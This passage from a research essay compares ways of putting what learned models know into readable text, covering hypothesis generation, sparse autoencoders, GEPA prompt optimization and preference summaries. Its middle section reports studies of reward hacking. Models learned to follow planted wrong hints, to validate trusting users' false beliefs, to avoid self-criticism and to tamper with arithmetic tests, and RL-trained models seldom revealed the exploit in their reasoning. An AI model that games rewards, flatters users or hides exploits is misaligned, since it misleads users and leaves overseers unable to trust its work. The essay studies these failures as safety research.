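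Each of these rules can be stated in a usable text, so the low scores mean that the models failed to find one. Even a rule with four levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 16 outcomes, which would fit on a page. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 52% on a subset of the datasets. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The researchers also inverted the admissions rules, so that an F in mathematics might get an applicant admitted. Three of the four models still found the simple rules, which shows that they can follow data that contradict their expectations. Average recovery of the more complicated inverted rules was below 15%.

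The score can be too high. Without seeing any data, models scored over 50% on the simplest admissions and shoe-buying rules. Liu, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' expectations suited those subjects, but the score also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a long list of guesses can score well. The score can also be too low, because a hypothesis may be true of the data without matching a planted one, as *Searching for What Matters* points out.

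### A share for real classifiers

HypoBench also has seven real tasks, from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting which papers other researchers will cite. For each task, it compares a Llama network with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled data, with language models that used written hypotheses. It tests each on data from the same source and on data from other sources or periods. We can use the averages to roughly calculate the share explained, taking chance as 50% and using a language model, Qwen, in place of people.

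| | Same source | Other sources or periods |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 84.7% | 77.3% |
| Best written hypotheses | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Share explained | 75% | 103% |

On data from the same source, the texts account for three quarters of the network's performance, well short of Christiano's guess. The 103% on the new data doesn't mean the texts contain everything the network learned. The network's accuracy fell by 7.4 points on that data, so some of what it had learned probably didn't hold there, and a text could omit it without losing accuracy. The texts' lead of 0.7 points is also too small to be meaningful, given standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

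The share depends heavily on who reads the text. On the new data, GPT-4o-mini was 75.3% accurate with hypotheses it wrote itself, a share of 93%. Llama was 64.5% accurate with the same hypotheses, a share of 53%, and slightly more accurate (66.9%) without any. Christiano's percentage refers to human judgments, and none of these figures is a good estimate of what people would achieve.

It isn't clear what makes up the missing quarter on the original data. Liu, Huang and colleagues say better hypotheses might close the gap, but that they can't tell because nobody knows the true rules behind real data. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) identifies the same weakness in other benchmarks built on real datasets, which generally lack a fully specified mechanism to check hypotheses against.

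A failed search is some evidence that no usable text exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search usually finds a text when there is one. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a usable text exists. A failed search should lower that estimate to about 6% if the search finds existing texts 94% of the time, but only to about 38% if it finds them 39% of the time. The 94% and 39% are roughly HypoBench's scores for the simplest rules and for those with deeper interactions, although the scores include partial credit and so aren't exactly probabilities. What a network learns from thousands of hotel reviews is probably closer to the more complicated rules, so the missing quarter is weak evidence for Barnes's doubt.

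A success is much stronger evidence, because if people who use a text match the classifier, and couldn't without it, a usable text exists. Planted rules can't settle the question for protein folding, however, because they come from features someone had already described in words. They test how well a system finds a text, but not whether one exists for knowledge nobody has yet put into words.

### Finding a pattern before naming it

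Researchers can first find a pattern in numerical form and then look for words that describe it, instead of guessing at texts. Barnes compares imitative generalization with a proposal called Microscope AI, in which people study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without running the network on the task. OpenAI's Clarity team had built a collection of pictures that show what individual neurons in image networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with it. This is an anecdote, and pictures conveyed much of the knowledge, but it suggests that people can learn from a network's internal features.

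Gradient descent can't adjust text directly, so *Explaining Datasets in Words* temporarily replaces each of the classifier's yes-or-no statements, such as "is about sports", with a list of numbers during the search. An existing network has already turned each article into a list of the same length. The system estimates how well a statement fits an article by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A small change in the statement's numbers changes this total only slightly, so gradient descent can improve the numbers step by step.

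The system then turns the numbers back into words. It sorts a sample of articles by their totals, shows them to GPT-3.5, and asks what kind of article tends to come late in the order. A second language model checks the proposed statements against the articles, and the system keeps the five that best match the totals. It then repeatedly removes the least useful statement in the classifier and searches for a replacement in the same way.

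To test the method, the researchers sorted news articles into 20 classes, each of which they defined by a topic, a place and a language. They also had the method group unlabeled texts by topic on five datasets. The F1 score in the table is 1 if a statement picks out exactly the right texts, and falls if it misses some or includes wrong ones.

| Method | Known classes | Groups without labels |
|---|---|---|
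| Asking a language model directly | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Numbers, without repeated replacement | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Repeated replacement, without numbers | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Short, correct statements exist in all of these tests, so a better search could find a lot that direct prompting missed. Even the full method often found only an approximation. For a group of encyclopedia articles about animals, the closest statement was "a specific species of plant or animal", which covered twice as many articles and scored 0.65. The statement for articles about films meant the same as the right answer but scored only 0.91, so the remaining errors must come from the model that applied the statement or from the original labels.

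In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that uses a few active features out of a large set to reconstruct the list of numbers that represents each text. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to a single recognisable idea. A statistical model then selects the features that best predict the label, such as whether readers clicked on a headline. Finally, a language model compares texts in which a selected feature is strongly active with texts in which it is inactive, and describes the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

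On artificial data, this method recovered the planted hypotheses better than earlier ones, with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher. On real data, Movva and colleagues report that it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings, using between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation that recent methods based on language models needed.

Separating the steps also shows where knowledge is lost. In the earlier example, the classifier is right 90% of the time and people with the text 78%. Suppose a simple model that uses the selected features directly, before anyone describes them, is right 84% of the time. The features then keep 34 of the classifier's 40 points above chance, or 85%, and the descriptions keep 28 of those 34, or 82%. Multiplying the two gives 70% again. If most of the loss were in the second step, a developer could try to get better descriptions of the same features.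 The existing ones may fit only extreme cases, because the language model is given texts in which the feature is either strong or absent.

Researchers can also remove a shortcut they already know about. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), the selection step works with any statistical model, so it can take other known variables into account. With squirreltail, for example, researchers could look for features that predict the species among plants from the same habitat, but only after someone had noticed the habitat.

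Sparse autoencoders have disappointed researchers in other uses. In response, Peng, Movva and colleagues, several of whom developed the method above, concede in *Position* (2025) that other methods may work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better at listing concepts nobody had thought to look for, which imitative generalization also needs. But the language model still has to describe those concepts in existing words. If a feature used in predicting protein structure matches no human concept, the description may be badly wrong even though the feature predicts well.

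### Learning through a prompt or through weights

Most of these hypotheses are a sentence long, but prompt optimization can produce a page or more. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for rewriting prompts and compares the results with what the same model learns when training changes its weights.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and runs the system on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the system's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and revises the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the revised prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a separate validation set. It then picks another prompt from the pool and repeats the process until it uses up its budget. Finally, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

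GEPA picks each prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task. A prompt that leads on six tasks is twice as likely to be picked as one that leads on three. On four of the benchmarks, always revising the prompt with the best average so far raised the average score from 48.84 to 54.89, while GEPA's method raised it to 61.28. The simpler search had therefore missed better prompts, this time on tasks for which nobody had planted an answer.

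One task is to answer questions that require information from two documents. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. The final version is a page of advice that tells the model to look for what the first document left out instead of rephrasing the question. In the prompt's example, the question is about the population of a region and the first document covers only one small parish, so the model should search for the whole region.

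For comparison, the researchers trained the same model, Qwen3 8B, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights to make its higher-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA had 1,839 to 7,051.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
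| Checking claims against documents | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| Getting help without revealing private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Mixed mathematics problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA's average gain is 261% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which had gained little on most of these tasks after 24,000 attempts. The figure can't mean that the prompts put into words everything the trained weights contained. The main comparison trained only a small set of added weights, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all of them. But in an experiment on reward hacking, optimized prompts fell short of reinforcement learning.

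On competition mathematics, the prompt achieved only 44% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Mathematical skill may be harder to put into instructions than a strategy for searching documents, much as direct prediction worked better than written programs on some ARC puzzles. But the test has only 30 problems, and GEPA may have missed a better prompt.

A prompt can also raise a score by getting a model to use abilities it already has, and it may then fail with a reader that lacks them. For example, the advice to search for the whole region helps only a model that can work out which region a parish belongs to.

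Agrawal and colleagues tested this by giving the prompts they had optimized with Qwen3 8B to a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score rose from 53.03 to 62.03, compared with 65.22 for prompts optimized with GPT-4.1 Mini, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. The share was almost nine tenths for the questions that need two documents, but only a third and a fifth for the two mathematics tests. The mathematics prompts optimized with Qwen3 may have contained worse advice, or advice that suited only Qwen3's mistakes.

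Prompts that carry over from one model to another may still affect people differently. When GEPA was set to lower a model's score without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed for it, it added trivia, such as the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. A person would probably have ignored the trivia, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

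## Can people find and remove the parts of a learned text that they reject?

Anyone can read the advice GEPA writes and delete a sentence they object to, which nobody can do with the weights that reinforcement learning adjusts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Biddulph and Carroll (2026), tests whether this difference helps against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers compute the score. A reader commenting on the study in June 2026 saw big similarities to imitative generalization.

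### Three rewards with a flaw

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks and put a deliberate flaw in each reward.

- The first uses multiple-choice exam questions, half of which come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model earns reward for following the hint when there is one, and for the right answer otherwise.
- In the second, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as that their tiles are tracking them. Notes from past conversations show whether each user takes AI advice on trust or checks it. The model earns reward for agreeing with the trusting users and correcting the skeptical ones.
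- In the third, the model builds chains of words such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice") and then criticizes its own chain. A second model reads the criticism before grading the chain, so admitting a weak link lowers the score.

They ran GEPA on each task and, separately, trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. An exploit that GEPA finds can affect the model only through the prompt. In the second task, one optimized prompt told the model to look through the user's history, debunk the claims of people who consult professionals, and validate the claims of people who follow advice without review.

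Most of the prompts that frequently led a model to use the exploit also described it. Reinforcement learning produced models that exploited the reward about as frequently, but their reasoning mentioned the exploit less consistently in all three tasks. In the second task, their reasoning sometimes stated that the user's idea was false, but almost never that the user's trust had determined the answer.

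The comparison somewhat favors prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can use the exploit without reasoning about it. Exploits in programming tasks usually require planning, and a model's reasoning tends to reveal them.

### Deleting the exploit

A language model then removed the passages that described the exploit and kept the rest of each prompt. Biddulph and Carroll distinguish the proxy reward, which the search maximizes, from the true reward, which measures what developers want. After the deletions, the proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the models used the exploit less.

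In the second task, the edited prompt still told the model to reply that there is no scientific evidence and to mention psychology, stress and fatigue. The search had found these instructions for skeptical users, but they suit trusting users as well. Deletion works less well when the search has found only a shortcut. If a guide to dogs identifies huskies only by the snow around them, deleting the mention of snow leaves no description of a husky. Nothing in the search favored a better description, because the snow already fitted D.

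Each run of GEPA ends with a single prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll think a person could check it carefully. But a model did the editing in their experiments, so the results don't show how reliably people would notice the passages to remove.

### What deletion leaves behind

Some exploits don't appear in the learned text because the model already uses them. In an early version of the word-chain task, the prompt asked for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote none, even before any optimization. The flawed reward favored this behavior, so GEPA didn't have to add an instruction for it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking for as many objections to each link as possible. Outside an experiment, developers may not know that a model already has a bad habit, and they wouldn't learn of it by reading the optimized prompt.

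In a few cases, deleting the main description of an exploit left phrases that still encouraged it. One prompt for the exam questions called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When the hint was a fake grading script, this phrase made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the task with false ideas, advice to use jargon like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm the user's beliefs. Even so, the edited prompts produced fewer exploits than the originals. Biddulph and Carroll expect that a careful person would find such phrases odd enough to investigate, which is plausible for the jargon but less plausible for the "logic engine" phrase.

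In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so the trained weights contained something that the prompts didn't. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's answers narrowed the gap, even without the model's reasoning. Developers could use this method to put part of what a network has learned into words, but they would have no text to inspect for the rest.

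*Countdown-Code* (2026) also removes a sentence from a prompt, but after training has changed the weights. The models had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the test. During training, the researchers ended the prompt with a sentence promising that the test would pass, and two Qwen models learned to cheat almost every time. After training, they hardly ever cheated when the researchers left the sentence out. Removing the sentence is an easy way to switch off the exploit, but the weights still contain it, and some other wording might bring it back.

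### The principles behind people's choices

Deletion is most useful when people don't know in advance what they are looking for, as with comparisons of chatbot replies. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. The chatbot may learn unintended habits from these choices, and there are too many pairs to read.

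Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress the choices into a short list of principles. They call the list a constitution, after a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies by written principles. A model looks at one pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The system merges near-duplicates and has a model apply each remaining principle to all the pairs. It drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps those with the largest surplus of right over wrong predictions. The aim is

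maximize agreement(choices, choices predicted from c), with at most n principles in c

where c is the constitution. The limit on length is the only thing in this formula that resembles a prior.

A model that already shares people's tastes can predict their choices without reading any principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed 648 human choices from the AlpacaEval collection. They wrote constitutions from half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 61% of the time with a constitution and 34% without one. The constitutions changed its judgments, but simply reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts would have given about 66% agreement, so the principles left out something that the instruction "choose the worse reply" might have supplied. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the constitutions that had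 helped GPT-4o.

Reading the principles still revealed habits that developers might want to remove. The researchers generated 400 candidates, picked suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. Preferring the reply with a numbered list predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. Preferring an "overly lengthy" reply predicted 57% of the choices in the Chatbot Arena dataset, and it applied to nearly every pair.

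These percentages don't show why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. If people chose long replies because they contain more information, for example, a developer who deleted the principle about length would also discard part of a reasonable preference for detail.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, as in the earlier work on generating hypotheses. Here each feature represents a way two replies differ, such as the use of emojis, and about four of the 32 features are active for any one pair. A language model describes each feature. The researchers keep a description only if a second model can use it to label new pairs and roughly reproduce the feature's values.

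Averaged over seven datasets, the features scored 0.672 at predicting people's choices and a reward model scored 0.766, where 0.5 is chance. The features' improvement over chance was therefore about two thirds of the reward model's. But these predictions used the features' numerical values. A person with only the descriptions would probably predict less well, since a short phrase rarely describes everything that activates a feature.

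In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing. A language model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random. So the feature descriptions often correspond to the reasons people give for their choices, though those accounts aren't always accurate.

A developer would want to know about some of these preferences. In LMArena, where the public compares chatbots, replies that refused the user's request won 31 percentage points less often, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples behind this preference, which improved safety on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance.

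Here people's objection led to corrected labels in D, and a network then learned from those labels as usual. This avoids the loss of accuracy from relying on a short text. But the features leave out a third of what the reward model had learned, and any bad preference in that third would survive unnoticed.

### Prompts that work without making sense

All of this editing assumes that people can tell what a text will make a model do by reading it. The sentence about the logic engine was in plain English, but *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) shows that many ordinary prompts can be replaced by a string that looks like nonsense to people and still makes a model behave in much the same way.

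They find such a string by maximum likelihood, searching for the prompt that best accounts for how the model responds to the original. In Christiano's formula, this corresponds to maximizing the fit and leaving out the prior, so nonsense that fits slightly better scores higher than a readable text.

The strings also work on models other than the one used to find them. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites studies in which machine-made prompts also worked on much larger models. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that this happens because current models share an architecture and much of their web training data. The evidence is mixed on whether the strings are more fragile than ordinary prompts. In research that *Evil twins are not that evil* describes, shuffling the words and word pieces damaged the strings more than, less than or about as much as it damaged ordinary prompts,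 depending on the family of models.

A nonsense prompt learned for one model can also help another, which weakens transfer between models as a test of whether a text means what it seems to mean. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, but that doesn't establish that the models were following advice a person could follow too. Researchers have to give a text to people to find out whether it works through its meaning.

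This worry probably doesn't apply to GEPA, which has a language model write the whole prompt. The nonsense strings come from searches that choose individual words or word pieces by their effect on a model. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and don't expect one unless someone trains the language model to write such prompts.

GEPA's score does not reward readability, so the prompts stay readable because of the model prior, the writing model's tendency to produce ordinary prose. That tendency might weaken if developers trained the writing model on how well its prompts perform, which Biddulph and Carroll suggest as a way to catch up with reinforcement learning. *Unnatural language processing* speculates that models could share information more efficiently through unnatural prompts. If that is right, such training would tend to make the prompts less readable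 without anyone asking for it.

### A veto after the search, or a prior inside it

People who delete a passage from an optimized prompt reject part of one finished text, whereas the prior in imitative generalization influences which text the search finds.

If a search misses a good text, someone who reads only the final result can reject it but still won't have a better one. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA's search from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They also object that GEPA doesn't label the reason for each revision, which makes the course of the search hard to interpret.

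One remedy is to send the objection back to the system that wrote the text, as Kovács and colleagues did with patterns for finding personal information in court decisions. A pattern for quantities was correct in both of its matches in the held-back documents, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers noticed this when they inspected the patterns, and they wrote one sentence telling the model never to treat such numbers as quantities. After one round of repairs, the score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The scores for two other criticized patterns rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points, and the score for demographic details, which nobody had criticized, fell by 2.7. Scores vary by about three points between repeated runs of the system, so only the gain for quantities is clearly real.

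Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, go further and make people's edits part of the fit. Their system learns a person's tastes from 20 choices, either between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. A language model has already worked out ten dimensions on which the options differ, such as emotional depth. After each choice, the system shows what it would infer on three of them, for instance that the person loves suspense. Some participants could affirm or remove each inference, and others could change its strength. The system then picks the weights θ that minimize

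−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term measures fit, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards θ̄, which summarizes the person's edits. Removing an inference pulls the weight for that dimension towards zero, but the choices can still pull it back. (Strictly speaking this isn't a human prior, because people see each choice before they judge the inference.)

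The table shows how many percentage points the edits add to the system's accuracy on choices left out of the fitting.

| What participants could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove an inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change its strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 could easily be due to chance. But people in all four groups preferred the summary of their tastes that included the edits, even in the group where the edits hadn't made predictions more accurate. People presumably know their own taste in films better than they know protein folding, so their approval of a text about protein folding would be even weaker evidence that it is accurate.

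The edits helped most after a few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated. Similarly, in the invented husky example, enough photographs put the white-pixels text ahead despite the prior. A veto avoids this because it amounts to a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can outweigh.

But the reliability of a veto depends heavily on how often the search produces bad texts. Suppose a reader catches nine out of ten bad texts and accepts every good one, and developers keep running new searches until the reader accepts a text. If half of the texts are bad, the accepted text will be bad 9% of the time. If 98% are bad, it will be bad 83% of the time, because the bad texts that the reader misses will outnumber the good ones. A prior that made bad texts less common would therefore also make the veto more reliable.

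A prior inside the search relies on a network's predictions of people's judgments, which can be wrong, whereas a veto relies on one person reading one text. Developers have not optimized that text to please the reader, but they would begin to do so if they repeated the search after every rejection.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) proposed an earlier way to put human preferences inside a search, using a prior over models that depends directly on what people prefer. It argues against simple proxies such as model size, citing a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Its prior favors models that people find interpretable, whereas imitative generalization needs people to judge whether a rule is likely to be true. The rule "white ground means husky" is very easy to interpret, so the prior could favor it even if people thought it was unlikely to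 be true.

The tasks of Biddulph and Carroll would suit a comparison between editing a prompt after GEPA has finished and rating prompts while it runs. Researchers could run GEPA unmodified and have people edit the final prompt, then run it again with people's plausibility ratings added to the score that decides which prompts GEPA keeps. Because the true reward is known in these tasks, researchers could measure which of the two prompts works better and whether editing the second improves it further.
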